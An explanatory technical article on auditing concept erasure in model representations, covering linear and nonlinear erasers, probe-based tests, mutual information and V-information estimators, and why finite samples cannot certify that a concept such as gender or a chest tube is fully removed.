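# Measuring how much concept information survives an erasure intervention

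## What erasure is and what a measurement of it must show

Concept erasure is a set of techniques for removing one attribute from a machine learning model's internal representations while changing everything else as little as possible. A representation, X, is the vector of numbers that a model computes for an input. For example, the language model BERT turns a short biography into 768 numbers, from which a simple classifier can learn to predict the person's profession and, usually, their gender. If the goal is to remove gender, then gender is the concept, and its recorded value for each biography is the concept label C. Profession, which the representation is meant to help predict, is the task label W.

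An eraser is a function, fitted on examples with known concept labels, that turns X into an edited representation X'. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) mentions fairness (keeping a classifier from using gender or race) and interpretability (removing a concept to see how the model's behaviour changes) as reasons to erase a concept. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) focuses on privacy. Hospitals increasingly share precomputed image representations instead of raw X-rays, and a representation released for detecting a collapsed lung may also reveal whether the patient had a chest tube, which is treatment history the recipient has no authority to learn.

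People can't tell whether a vector of 768 numbers still encodes gender by looking at it, so auditors usually train a probe, a classifier that predicts C from X'. Training selects the probe from a probe family, such as all linear classifiers, and the auditor compares its score with a chance baseline, the score reachable without looking at X'. Residual information is whatever X' still reveals about C. Auditors can wrongly declare an erasure complete when residual information remains, or wrongly declare it failed when the eraser did what it was designed to do.

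### What a linear eraser does

Belrose and colleagues introduced LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), which first "whitens" the representation, rescaling and rotating it so that its components are uncorrelated and have equal variance. It then finds the direction along which the whitened representation covaries with C, projects that direction away, and undoes the whitening. The result is X' = X − S⁺PS(X − μ), where μ is the mean of X, S is the whitening matrix, S⁺ is its pseudoinverse (the matrix that reverses it) and P is the projection onto the direction S·Cov(X, C). For a two-valued concept this removes at most one dimension, and no other affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant) achieves the same protection with a smaller average squared change to X. On BERT representations of biographies, logistic regression could predict gender no better than chance after LEACE, while accuracy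 at predicting profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

This protection is called linear guardedness. It means that no linear predictor of C from X' has a lower expected loss than the best constant prediction, under any convex loss, including the cross-entropy that logistic regression minimises. Linear guardedness holds exactly when every class has the same mean. Suppose the means are equal. By Jensen's inequality, a linear predictor's average loss over a class is at least the loss of its average prediction for that class, which is its prediction at the class mean. Since all classes share one mean, this prediction is the same for every class, and using it as a constant does at least as well as the linear predictor. Now suppose the means differ and C takes two values. At the best constant prediction under cross-entropy, the gradient of the loss with respect to the probe's weights is −p(1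 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀), where p is the share of examples with C = 1 and μ₁ and μ₀ are the class means of X'. This gradient is not zero, so some small change in the weights lowers the loss and guardedness fails.

Full statistical independence of X' and C is a much stronger condition. It requires the whole distribution of X' to be identical for every value of C, including its variances, correlations, clusters and tails as well as its means. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) defines guardedness relative to a family of predictors, using V-information, which counts only the information that family can extract. Independence is then the special case in which the family is unrestricted.

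### An example with one number

Let X' be a single number and let the two values of C be equally common. X' follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and a standard deviation of 1 when C = 0 and 2 when C = 1. The class means are equal, so X' linearly guards C. A logistic regression trained on unlimited data has a slope of zero and outputs a probability of one half for every example.

The concept is still easy to detect, since large positive or negative values are more likely to come from the wide distribution. The log-odds that C = 1 are 3X'²/8 − ln 2, which cross zero where |X'| is about 1.36. Guessing C = 1 when |X'| is above that threshold and C = 0 otherwise is right for 82.6% of the narrow class and 49.7% of the wide one, or about 66% overall. AUROC is the probability that a score ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. |X'| has an AUROC of about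 0.70, while X' itself has exactly 0.5. Logistic regression is useless on X' alone, but adding X'² as a second input would make it the best possible classifier.

Linear guardedness is a statement about convex losses, and accuracy is not a convex loss. A linear classifier that guesses C = 1 whenever X' exceeds 1.36 is right about 58% of the time, because most points above that threshold come from the wider class. Whether any linear probe beats chance therefore depends on the loss function.

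### Nonlinear erasers and the usual test data

Nonlinear erasers try to close this gap. Kernel methods such as kSAL map the representation into a richer feature space and erase linearly there. Adversarial methods such as AdS train a network to predict the concept and train the model to make that prediction fail. FaRM and KRaM use rate-distortion, a measure of how much space a set of vectors takes up. Obliviator directly minimises HSIC, a kernel-based measure of dependence that, under suitable conditions, is zero only if X' and C are independent. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) combines an HSIC penalty with an autoencoder that must be able to rebuild X when also given C.

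A method that aims for independence may not achieve it. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) tested fine-tuned BERT representations with nonlinear probes. The best of the earlier methods still left probe accuracy 12 to 14 percentage points above chance, depending on the dataset. They were promoting their own method, Obliviator, which did get close to chance. Simai and colleagues prove that perfect reconstruction and true independence would together suffice for complete nonlinear protection, but they make clear that the proof does not show that training on a finite sample will produce a representation that meets those conditions.

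A handful of datasets recur in this literature. Simai and colleagues describe the text collections and He and colleagues the image collections:

| Dataset | Contents | Task label W | Concept label C | Accuracy from always guessing the commoner C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias in Bios | Short biographies | Profession (28 classes) | Gender | 53.7% |
| DIAL-Sentiment | Tweets | Happy or sad | Race | 63.1% |
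| DIAL-Mention | Tweets | Whether the tweet mentions another user | Race | 50% |
| CelebA | 202,599 face images with 40 yes/no attributes | Any attribute | Any other attribute | Varies |
| CANDID-PTX | 19,237 chest X-rays | Collapsed lung | Chest tube | 92.6% |

The race labels in the DIAL data are dialect labels (African-American English or Standard American English) used as a proxy for race. The last column is needed to interpret results, because 63% accuracy would be a sizeable leak on DIAL-Mention but no leak on DIAL-Sentiment.

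### From "the probe is at chance" to "the concept is gone"

Most claims of successful erasure rest on this inference. It needs six premises, and any of them can be false while the others hold.

1. The reported number would move if information remained. Take the one-number example again, but make C = 1 rare, at 5% of examples. Always guessing C = 0 is now right 95% of the time, and the best possible reader of X' manages only about 95.4%. Accuracy has almost stopped responding to the leak. The AUROC of |X'| is still 0.70, since it does not depend on how common each class is.

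2. The probe family contains a reader able to find the information. In the one-number example the linear family does not. The same happens with real data: after LEACE on CelebA, He and colleagues found that a linear probe tested on new images reached an average AUROC of 0.538 to 0.554 across four image models, while a small neural network reached 0.863 to 0.903 on the same representations. Levy, Goldman and Tsarfaty (2023), in *Is Probing All You Need?*, give a case from language. They labelled words as masculine or feminine by their position along a "gender direction" in BERT's representation space, then applied RLACE, another linear eraser. A linear probe fell from 99.95% to 48.7%. Yet a standard test of association with career and family words barely changed (1.17 to 1.13), and neither did the correlation between a word's bias and the bias of its nearest neighbours (0.638 to 0.601). The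 near-perfect starting score is unsurprising, given that a linear projection produced the labels, but the neighbourhoods clearly kept their gendered structure.

3. Training found that reader. A family can contain an excellent probe that the optimiser never reaches, or that the auditor discards. He and colleagues ran into this with their chest X-rays. Their procedure trained a logistic regression and a neural network and kept whichever did better on a small validation set, which was sometimes the logistic regression. Among patients with the same diagnosis, the selected probes detected chest tubes with AUROCs of 0.671 and 0.648 for two of the image models. The neural network alone reached 0.723 and 0.731. Simai and colleagues guard against bad luck in training by starting each probe three times from different random weights and reporting the highest accuracy. They also use five hidden layers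 where much earlier work used one, on the grounds that a weaker probe would understate leakage.

4. The auditor tested the eraser on fresh data. LEACE equalises the class means of the sample it was fitted to, so a logistic regression trained and scored on that same sample has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 by construction. He and colleagues duly observed 0.5 for every CelebA attribute pair and every model, which is a check on the code and no evidence about new faces. Some studies have good reason to fit on everything. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026), a study of chest X-ray models, fitted LEACE on all records of its 15,000 sampled patients, test patients included, because it used erasure as an analytical tool and did not propose to deploy it. Its residual scores should not be carried over to patients the eraser has never seen.

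5. There were enough test examples. With 100 test examples split evenly between the classes, a probe whose true accuracy is 55% will score 50% or less about 18% of the time. Large datasets do not always solve this, because the count that matters is often that of the rarest relevant group. CANDID-PTX has over 19,000 images, but each test fold held only 34 showing a chest tube without a collapsed lung.

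6. The adversary of concern has no more than the probe had. More labelled examples or more computing power would be an obvious advantage, but side information can matter even when erasure is perfect. He and colleagues give a neat construction. Let W and C be independent fair coin flips, and let X' record only whether they differ. X' is then fully independent of C, so no probe of any kind can beat chance on it. Someone who knows W can read off C with certainty.

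The second premise is probably the one that fails most often in published work, because many erasers are linear and a linear probe is the natural first check. It can also fail less obviously. Ravfogel and colleagues construct two-dimensional data with one cluster in each quadrant, arranged so that no linear predictor can recover C. A linear classifier with four output classes can still identify the quadrant, and the quadrant determines C. The predictions of an ordinary task classifier with many classes, such as 28 professions, could therefore reveal a concept that a linear probe for that concept would miss.

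### From "the probe beats chance" to "erasure failed"

If a probe predicts C from X' on new data, some information about C has survived, but the eraser may still have done what it guarantees. A neural network that reaches an AUROC of 0.9 after LEACE is a serious problem for anyone relying on LEACE for privacy, yet LEACE may still have worked, because its guarantee covers only linear predictors. Even a linear classifier can beat chance on a representation that satisfies linear guardedness exactly, as the 58% cut in the one-number example does.

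Even when a linear probe beats chance under a convex loss, the result has more than one possible explanation. One is sampling error. The eraser estimates the class means from a finite sample, which leaves a small difference between them in the wider population. This could account for at least part of the 0.538 to 0.554 on CelebA.

A probe can also rely on a correlated feature. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, show that a probe puts weight on features other than the concept's own, even in a setting designed to favour the concept's features. In CANDID-PTX, 1,253 of the 1,423 images with a chest tube also show a collapsed lung, so a probe can do well at detecting tubes by detecting collapsed lungs, which the representation is supposed to encode.

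Chance can also inflate the best probe score, and the effect grows with the number of probes an auditor tries. Suppose X' contains no information about the concept, and an auditor tries twenty unrelated probes, each on its own 100 balanced test examples. The best of them will score around 59% on average. Restarts of one probe on a shared test set are less independent, so reporting their maximum inflates the score less, but still inflates it. Reporting the best of several runs therefore protects against undertrained probes but makes a false alarm more likely, unless the auditor applies the same selection to the chance baseline.

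These considerations matter most when a probe's accuracy is close to the baseline. On Bias in Bios, Simai and colleagues describe a gender accuracy of around 56% as approximately random chance, although always guessing "male" would score 53.7%. That two-point gap could be residual information or noise, depending on the size of the test set and how the probe was chosen. Its importance depends on how much leakage the auditor agreed to tolerate before seeing the result.

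## Mutual information between the representation and the concept

To agree on a tolerable amount of leakage, an auditor needs a unit for leakage, preferably one that does not depend on the choice of probe. Mutual information provides one. It builds on entropy, which measures the uncertainty about C before anyone has looked at X':

H(C) = −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c)

The sum runs over the values of C and the result is in bits. A concept with two equally common values has an entropy of 1 bit. The chest tubes in CANDID-PTX have an entropy of only about 0.38 bits, because they are rare. The conditional entropy H(C|X') is the average uncertainty about C that remains after reading X'. Mutual information is the difference between the two:

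I(X';C) = H(C) − H(C|X')

It is never below zero and never above H(C).

In the earlier one-number example, X' has a standard deviation of 1 when C = 0 and 2 when C = 1. Given X' = x, the probability that C = 1 is 1/(1 + 2e^(−3x²/8)). At x = 0 this is one third, which leaves 0.92 bits of uncertainty about C. At x = 3 it is 94%, which leaves 0.34 bits. The uncertainty averages 0.866 bits over the distribution of X', so the mutual information is about 0.13 bits.

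For a balanced two-valued concept, the mutual information limits the accuracy of every possible reader. By Fano's inequality, a reader's error rate e must satisfy h(e) ≥ H(C|X'), where h(e) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability e. A leak of 0.13 bits therefore allows an accuracy of at most 71% (the best reader in the example gets 66%), and a leak of 0.01 bits allows at most 56%. But mutual information is an average, so the leak would also be 0.01 bits if X' fully revealed C for one person in a hundred and nothing about anyone else.

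### Why zero is the strictest standard

The mutual information between X' and C is zero exactly when they are independent. In that case, no classifier of any size that sees only X' can beat the best constant prediction, under any loss. A classifier that also has side information might still use X' to help predict C.

Unlike any probe score, mutual information also can never increase under an eraser that uses only X. This is the data-processing inequality. The information that X and X' jointly carry about C equals I(X;C), because X' is computed from X alone and adds nothing. This joint information also equals I(X';C) plus whatever X adds once X' is known, which cannot be negative. So I(X';C) ≤ I(X;C).

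If the eraser is invertible, the same argument also works in the other direction, so the two quantities are equal. Rotating, rescaling or scrambling a representation therefore erases no information about C. In the one-number example, the sign of X' has no bearing on C, so replacing X' by its square leaves 0.13 bits, while keeping only the sign leaves zero.

The inequality does not cover an eraser that also receives each example's true concept label. Suppose X consists of whole numbers and is independent of C. If an eraser subtracts each class's estimated mean, 4.98 for one class and 5.03 for the other, the decimals of X' reveal C for every example.

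### The classifier bound

The simplest estimator reuses the probe. Train a classifier that outputs a probability q(c|x) for each value of the concept, then compute its cross-entropy on fresh examples, which is the average of −log₂ q for the true label. In expectation, cross-entropy equals H(C|X') plus a penalty for the gap between the classifier's probabilities and the true ones. The penalty is never negative, so subtracting cross-entropy from H(C) gives a lower bound:

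I(X';C) ≥ H(C) − cross-entropy

In the one-number example, logistic regression on X' has a cross-entropy of 1 bit and the bound is zero. Adding X'² as an input lowers the cross-entropy to 0.866 bits, and the bound reaches the true value. An estimate can therefore go up after erasure, even though the true mutual information cannot, because the eraser put the remaining information into a form the classifier can use more easily.

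The bound depends on the classifier's probabilities as well as its guesses. A classifier that used the best threshold but assigned 99% probability to every guess would be right 66% of the time and have a cross-entropy of about 2.3 bits, giving a useless bound of −1.3 bits. Lowering the assigned probability to 66% raises the bound to 0.08 bits. Auditors should therefore calibrate the probabilities on separate data, then compute the bound on examples not used for training or calibration. A network that has memorised its training labels has a training cross-entropy near zero, so computing the bound on those examples would indicate nearly a full bit of leakage even if the representation were pure noise.

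*Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) gives a worst-case guarantee for the sampling error. If the loss on a single example lies between 0 and F, the average loss over N examples is within F√(ln(2/δ)/(2N)) of the true cross-entropy with probability at least 1 − δ. Clipping the probabilities of a two-valued concept to between 1% and 99% makes F about 6.6 bits, so 10,000 test examples give a margin of 0.09 bits at 95% confidence. This margin is small enough to prove the leak in the one-number example, but too large to prove a leak of 0.05 bits. A normal approximation usually gives a much narrower interval, but without the guarantee.

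McAllester and Stratos estimate mutual information as a difference between two cross-entropies. They note that this estimate is neither an upper nor a lower bound, because both terms can be too high. The classifier bound mostly avoids this problem, since counting labels gives a nearly exact estimate of H(C) when the concept has only a few values.

### Nearest-neighbour estimators

Nearest-neighbour estimators compare densities without using a classifier. Brian Ross proposed one in 2014 for a discrete label and a continuous vector. For each example, this estimator finds the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour with the same label, then counts the m examples of any label within that distance. If N_c of the N examples have that label, the ratio (k/N_c)/(m/N) estimates how much denser the example's own class is at that point than the data as a whole. The average logarithm of this ratio, with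 a correction for small counts, estimates the mutual information.

Suppose there are 1,000 examples, half in each class, and k = 3. If six examples lie within the distance, the ratio is 1 and the example contributes nothing. If only the three with the same label lie within it, the ratio is 2 and the example contributes one bit.

The estimate is neither an upper nor a lower bound, and it gets worse quickly as dimensions are added. Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025) explain in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* that accurate estimation takes far more than (A/a)^K samples, where A is the range of each coordinate, a is the size of the density's smallest feature, and K is the total number of dimensions. Even with features half as wide as the range, 768 dimensions would require more than 10²³¹ samples. With any realistic sample, the nearest neighbours are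 so far away that the method averages over fine differences between the classes and will often miss a leak. According to the same paper, traditional estimators often fail beyond about ten dimensions.

### Neural estimators

Neural estimators train a network called a critic, which gives a score T(x,c) to a representation and a concept label. The critic sees real pairs and shuffled pairs, in which the label comes from a randomly chosen other example. Writing E for an average over each kind of pair, two common estimators maximise these quantities:

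- MINE: E_real[T] − log E_shuffled[e^T]
- NWJ: E_real[T] − E_shuffled[e^(T−1)]

InfoNCE instead gives the critic a batch of K pairs and rewards it for matching each representation to its own label among the K. With exact averages, all three estimators are lower bounds on the mutual information for any critic. InfoNCE can't exceed log K, but for a batch of 128 that limit is 7 bits, and a two-valued concept carries at most 1 bit.

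With finite samples, MINE is no longer guaranteed to give a lower bound on the mutual information. The logarithm of a sample average is too low on average, and MINE subtracts it, so the estimate can be too high. MINE and NWJ also both average the exponentials of scores, so a few rare pairs with very high scores can dominate the average.

There is little reason to accept these problems when the concept has only a few values. Setting q(c|x) proportional to p(c)e^T(x,c) turns any critic T into a classifier. With exact averages, the classifier bound is at least as high as the MINE value for the same critic, which is at least as high as the NWJ value. The classifier sums over the possible labels exactly, so it doesn't need to estimate an exponential average from shuffled pairs. Neural estimators are designed for pairs of high-dimensional variables, such as two images, for which that sum is infeasible.

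### What recent benchmarks found

Benchmarks of these estimators nearly always involve two high-dimensional variables, but they still show how well the methods work on long vectors. *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese and colleagues, 2026) pairs CIFAR-10 photographs so that their classes share a known amount of information, from 0 to 2.3 nats (a nat is 1.44 bits), and applies the estimators to embeddings of the images. KSG and WKL are nearest-neighbour methods, and the two versions of MINDE use diffusion models.

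| Estimator | Error when the true value is 0 (16 dimensions) | Largest error (16 dimensions) | Largest error (512 dimensions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KSG | 0.00 | 0.01 | Did not finish |
| WKL | 0.00 | 2.30 | Did not finish |
| MINE | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| NWJ | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| InfoNCE | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| MINDE-C | 0.07 | 0.23 | Numerical failure |
| MINDE-J | 4.06 | 6.50 | Numerical failure |

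WKL's error equalled the true mutual information in every setting, as it would for an estimator that always returned zero. Such an estimator would pass any erasure. MINDE-J was off by about 4 nats when the true mutual information was zero, so it could fail an erasure that had removed all the concept information.

MINE, NWJ and InfoNCE did well at 512 dimensions, but these results probably overstate how well they would do in erasure audits. The classes must have been well separated in these embeddings, since KSG was almost exact at 16 dimensions, whereas an eraser tries to make classes hard to separate. On raw handwritten digits, with 784 pixels per image, MINE's error was 0.24 nats and NWJ's was 0.41 when the true value was 0.5. Foresti and colleagues also found that such estimators failed completely on uncompressed CIFAR-10 images, and they recommend compressing the data first. Compression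 cannot increase mutual information (the data-processing inequality), so it is safe for an auditor who wants a lower bound, but it may discard the concept information that survived erasure.

Experiments by Abdelaleem and colleagues give some idea of when neural estimators work. They passed a small set of shared hidden variables through random neural networks to produce two 500-dimensional vectors with 4 bits of mutual information. With 10 hidden variables, 256 samples were enough for an accurate estimate. With 100, the estimates were too low even with around 100,000 samples, and with 500 they were far too low. For a linear Gaussian model, they derive that the number of samples needed is proportional to the square of the number of hidden variables and inversely proportional to the mutual information. Audits need to detect small leaks, and if this scaling carries over, a leak of 0.01 bits needs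 400 times as many samples as one of 4 bits.

They also propose checking the estimate by splitting the data into more and more subsets, estimating the mutual information on each, and seeing whether the estimates extrapolate along a straight line to an infinite sample. If the line is curved, the estimate is unreliable, but a straight line does not prove reliability because, as they acknowledge, a critic that is too limited can give a stable wrong answer. Their procedure stops training when the held-out estimate peaks but reports the training estimate from that moment, so an auditor who wants a defensible lower bound should report the held-out estimate.

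### The limit on lower bounds

Large amounts of mutual information are even harder to estimate, and McAllester and Stratos prove that no estimator can fully solve this problem. Suppose a procedure takes N samples, with N at least 50, and returns a number that, for every possible distribution, is a valid lower bound on the mutual information with probability at least 99%. Then, whatever distribution the data come from, the number will be at most 2 ln N + 5 nats with probability at least 96%.

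The proof replaces the true distribution with a substitute that has much lower entropy. The substitute agrees with the true distribution on the most common outcomes and confines all the rare ones to a limited set. A sample can reveal the difference only if a rare outcome occurs twice, and a birthday-paradox calculation shows that this seldom happens. Since the procedure must give a correct result for the substitute, it must also return a small number for the true distribution.

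Some estimators fall far short when mutual information is large, as it can be for variables such as translated sentences. In a test with 128-dimensional Gaussian vectors and a true value of 106 nats, MINE returned 35 and a version of InfoNCE returned 4.85, the logarithm of its batch size. *InfoBridge* (2025), which introduces a competing estimator, also found that MINE and InfoNCE fail to recover high values in tests with up to 160 dimensions.

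The sample-size limit hardly matters when measuring information about the concept. With 50 samples, the limit is about 18 bits, whereas gender in Bias in Bios has an entropy of just under 1 bit, and a concept with 28 values has at most about 4.8 bits. The limit would matter if the concept were something like personal identity in a huge population, or if the auditor wanted to measure I(X';X), the total information the eraser preserved.

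### Why samples alone cannot certify erasure

Showing that erasure failed requires a lower bound on I(X';C), while showing that it succeeded requires an upper bound. The only upper bound available without further work is H(C), which does not depend on the eraser.

A thought experiment shows why more data does not fix this. Let C be a fair coin flip, and let the first coordinate of X' be a number between 0 and 1 with random digits, except that the 40th decimal is even when C = 0 and odd when C = 1. The 40th decimal determines C, so the mutual information between X' and C is 1 bit. But an ordinary neural network cannot distinguish numbers that differ only in the 40th decimal, so it stays at chance however much data it is trained on.

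An auditor could detect this trick by checking each decimal in turn, but that check would miss a less regular rule. If we divide the interval into 10⁴⁰ cells, give each cell a permanent label by coin flip, and let C be the label of the cell that contains X', then C is still a function of X' and the mutual information is still 1 bit. In a sample of 100,000 examples, the chance that any two share a cell is below 10⁻³⁰. Unless two do, the concept labels in the sample are independent coin flips, exactly as they would be if X' and C were independent.

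Suppose a procedure uses 100,000 examples and, when X' and C are independent, returns "at most 0.01 bits" 95% of the time. Averaged over all possible labellings of the cells, it returns the same answer almost as often. It must therefore be wrong about 95% of the time for at least one labelling. This holds for every possible probe, estimator and statistical test.

An upper bound on mutual information is equivalent to a lower bound on H(C|X'), which amounts to a guarantee that no better classifier exists. McAllester and Stratos similarly end their paper by saying that nobody can rule out future models with dramatically lower cross-entropy. Their theorem concerns large entropies, though, and does not itself cover a two-valued concept.

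Milder cases are more plausible than a normal eraser that creates a table of 10⁴⁰ random labels. For example, an eraser that multiplies a revealing coordinate by one millionth, instead of by zero, is invertible and removes no information. A probe with an ordinary penalty on large weights may find nothing there until somebody rescales the coordinate. Limited numerical precision doesn't rule out surviving information either. A standard 32-bit number has only about seven significant digits, but 768 of them together have over 5,000, and a rule can use them jointly.

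### Assumptions that make an upper bound possible

Every solution restricts the distribution or the reader. The simplest restriction on the distribution is to limit X' to a small number of values. If there are 1,000 possible values and a million examples, the auditor can count how often each value occurs with each concept label and put a confidence interval around the result. A data publisher can guarantee this by design, for instance by releasing only each representation's cluster number, though this discards detail.

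Smoothness is a weaker restriction. If the probability of C can change only slowly as X' moves, nearby examples provide evidence about each other, and C can't be hidden in the decimals of X'. But the auditor then needs enough examples to cover the space, and that number grows exponentially with dimension, as in the nearest-neighbour methods, unless the data lie close to a low-dimensional surface. Smoothness is also hard to check, because the data can't rule out variation on a scale finer than the distance between examples.

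Adding random noise to X' before release guarantees a smooth distribution, so smoothness doesn't have to be assumed. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ in every coordinate, and an average squared distance R² between X' and its mean, the leak is at most R²/(2σ² ln 2) bits, whatever the distribution of X'. This follows from the data-processing inequality, since the noisy vector can't carry more information about C than about X'. For 768 coordinates with unit variance, guaranteeing a leak of at most 0.01 bits this way requires noise with a standard deviation of about 235, which would destroy nearly all the other information in the vector. Smaller amounts of noise still remove the far decimals, but give a useful bound only when combined with other assumptions.

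Foresti and colleagues show that the MINDE estimator effectively measures a slightly noisy copy of the data, and that the mutual information between two almost perfectly correlated Gaussian variables falls sharply when even a little noise is added. An auditor who used such an estimator on a representation released without noise would be measuring a safer representation than the one the recipient gets.

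Assumptions about structure can also make the problem easier. *Mutual Information in High-Dimensional Neural Coding* (2026) studies large groups of neurons, assuming that they respond independently of each other once the stimulus is fixed. The equivalent assumption for X' is that its coordinates are independent within each class. This is risky after erasure, because the remaining information may lie entirely in how coordinates combine, as in the data with one cluster in each quadrant.

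### Perfect erasure on a finite set

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) uses the first of these assumptions to construct erasers with I(X';C) = 0. It assumes that X takes finitely many values, that the eraser takes X but not C as input, and that each value of X occurs with only one value of C, so X initially determines C.

Suppose C is a fair coin flip. When C = 0, X is x₁ with probability 70% and x₂ with probability 30%, and when C = 1, X is x₃ or x₄ with the same probabilities. The eraser maps x₁ and x₃ to one value of X' and x₂ and x₄ to another. Both classes produce the first value 70% of the time, so X' is independent of C. Entropy falls from 1.88 bits for X to 0.88 bits for X', so the eraser removed exactly the 1 bit that identified the class.

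If an eraser is perfect, so that I(X';C) = 0, X' retains at most H(X|C) bits of information about X, where H(X|C) is the entropy of X within a class. The simple matching in the example reaches this bound because the two classes have the same set of probabilities. If x₃ and x₄ had probabilities of 60% and 40%, the eraser would need randomness. It could always send x₃ to the first output and send x₄ there a quarter of the time, which restores the 70–30 split. Erasure would still be perfect, but X' would retain only 0.72 bits, below the bound of 0.93. Finding the random assignment that retains the most information is NP-hard in general, and the paper uses a greedy approximation.

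Simai and colleagues derive the same upper bound, H(X|C), for their autoencoder. They too prove it only for discrete variables, and they add the assumption that everything in X apart from the concept is independent of the concept.

The proof assumes that the probabilities are known. This is reasonable for word vectors, because a vocabulary of English words is finite, but there are so many possible comments that almost every new one is absent from the training sample. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* estimates the densities from samples when it tests its method on 3,072-dimensional GPT-4 embeddings, so the theorem no longer guarantees zero leakage. The reported leakage is a lower bound because it is measured with a classifier. The results show strong protection against that classifier, but a better one might find more.

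### Invertible encoders

The perfect eraser works by merging inputs from different classes, which most encoders and erasers don't do. Pimentel and colleagues described what this implies for language models in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020). If an encoder gives every text a different vector, the text can in principle be recovered from the vector. Applying the data-processing inequality in both directions then shows that X contains exactly as much information about C as the text did. The same is true of a network with random weights or an encryption algorithm, so the mutual information between X and gender is a property of the biographies and doesn't measure what BERT has learned.

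LEACE removes at most one direction for gender, so two biographies get the same X' only if their original vectors differ along that direction alone, which practically never happens in a finite collection of texts. In exact arithmetic, the mutual information I(X';C) is therefore the same after LEACE as before, even though logistic regression can no longer predict gender. Mutual information doesn't reflect this change because it assumes a reader with unlimited knowledge and computing power, including a lookup table of every text and its vector. V-information does reflect it, because it limits the reader to a chosen family of probes.

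## Information usable by a limited reader

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) introduced V-information, which measures how much a particular kind of reader can learn. The auditor chooses a probe family V, then calculates how much access to X' improves the best prediction of the concept that a probe in V can make.

Formally, V is a set of functions, each of which takes either a representation x or a blank input ∅ and returns a probability for every value of C. Write f[x](c) for the probability that f gives to c after seeing x. The uncertainty without and with the representation is then:

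- H_V(C) = inf E[−log₂ f[∅](C)]
- H_V(C|X') = inf E[−log₂ f[X'](C)]

Here inf is the lowest value that members of V can reach or get arbitrarily close to. The first quantity is the V-entropy, the second is the conditional V-entropy, and V-information is the difference:

I_V(X'→C) = H_V(C) − H_V(C|X')

The arrow is there because direction matters. Multiplying two large primes is easy, for example, but recovering them from their product is not.

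V must also satisfy a condition that Xu and colleagues call optional ignorance, which means that a reader can always ignore its input. If some member of V ever outputs a distribution P, then V must contain a member that outputs P for every input, including the blank one. Logistic regression meets this condition because setting its weights to zero makes its output constant. A logistic regression whose single weight is fixed at 1 fails it because the model cannot ignore X'. If X' is standard normal noise and C is balanced, this restricted model's cross-entropy is at best 1.16 bits, against 1 bit for a blank input, so its "information" would be −0.16 bits. Under optional ignorance, V-information is never negative, and it is zero whenever X' and C are independent.

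### From linear functions to all functions

If V contains every function, its best member outputs the true probabilities, and V-information equals mutual information. If V contains only functions whose log-odds are linear in X', as in logistic regression, V-information is zero exactly when X' linearly guards C. LEACE therefore sets linear V-information to zero.

The one-number example, with standard deviations of 1 and 2, gives different amounts of information for different families:

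| Probe family | V-information (bits) |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression on X' | 0 |
| One cut on X', with a free probability on each side | 0.045 |
| Logistic regression on X' and X'² | 0.13 |
| All functions | 0.13 |

The second row uses the best cut, at about 2. A single cut is about as simple as a classifier can be, yet it finds information that logistic regression misses. Neither family of classifiers contains the other, so the claim "simple probes find nothing" is well defined only if the auditor names the family.

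When one family contains another, the larger one extracts at least as much information, provided both can output the true base rates of C. V-information is also a lower bound on mutual information if the family can output those base rates. Without this condition, the bound can fail. For example, if a family can only give a probability of 99% or 1%, and X' fully reveals a balanced concept, the family's average log loss on a blank input is 3.33 bits, because it must assign 99% to one value and that value is wrong half the time. With X', the loss falls to 0.01 bits. The V-information is therefore 3.3 bits, although the concept has an entropy of 1 bit.

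### Estimating it from two trained models

Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2022), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, estimate V-information by training one model to predict the label from the input and another to predict it from an empty string. The second model can learn only the label frequencies. The estimate is the difference between the two models' average losses on held-out data. For a concept with a few values, the auditor can replace the second model with the label frequencies in the training set.

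Overfitting can show up in the estimate before it shows up in accuracy. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained four language models on SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. After ten epochs (passes through the data), the estimate was at its lowest for all four, although test accuracy had declined only slightly. The models assigned lower probability to the right answers but did not yet get many more wrong. An auditor who tracks only accuracy might therefore train too long and underreport the leak.

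Accuracy can be perfect when the estimate is near zero. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that a classifier might always give the right label the higher probability, but only barely. If that probability is 51% every time, the estimate is just 0.03 bits. Scaling up the weights of an ordinary logistic regression could fix this, so its true V-information would be 1 bit. The problem arises when training stops early or when a heavy penalty keeps the weights small.

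Xu and colleagues also bound the error of an estimate. Their estimator uses the lowest average loss that any member of V achieves on the N examples themselves. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, this estimate differs from the true V-information by at most

4R + 2B√(2 ln(1/δ)/N)

where all log-probabilities lie between −B and B, and R is the Rademacher complexity of the family's log-probabilities. Rademacher complexity measures how well a family can match random plus and minus signs attached to the N examples. Rich families can match them well, so they need more data. For common families, R shrinks in proportion to 1/√N.

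This bound puts an upper limit on how much a reader in V could extract, whatever the distribution, and no such limit is possible for mutual information. The rule hidden in the 40th decimal doesn't invalidate the bound, because a family that can't use the rule gets no V-information from it. But the bound is very loose for typical audits. With 10,000 examples, probabilities clipped to between 1% and 99%, and 95% confidence, the second term alone is 0.36 bits. For logistic regression on 768 standardised coordinates, with a weight vector of length at most 1, a standard estimate of the first term is 1.6 bits, which is more than the entropy of gender. Reducing that term to 0.01 bits would take about 250 million examples.

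The bound also assumes that training finds the best member of V. This is realistic for logistic regression, whose loss is convex, but not for neural networks.

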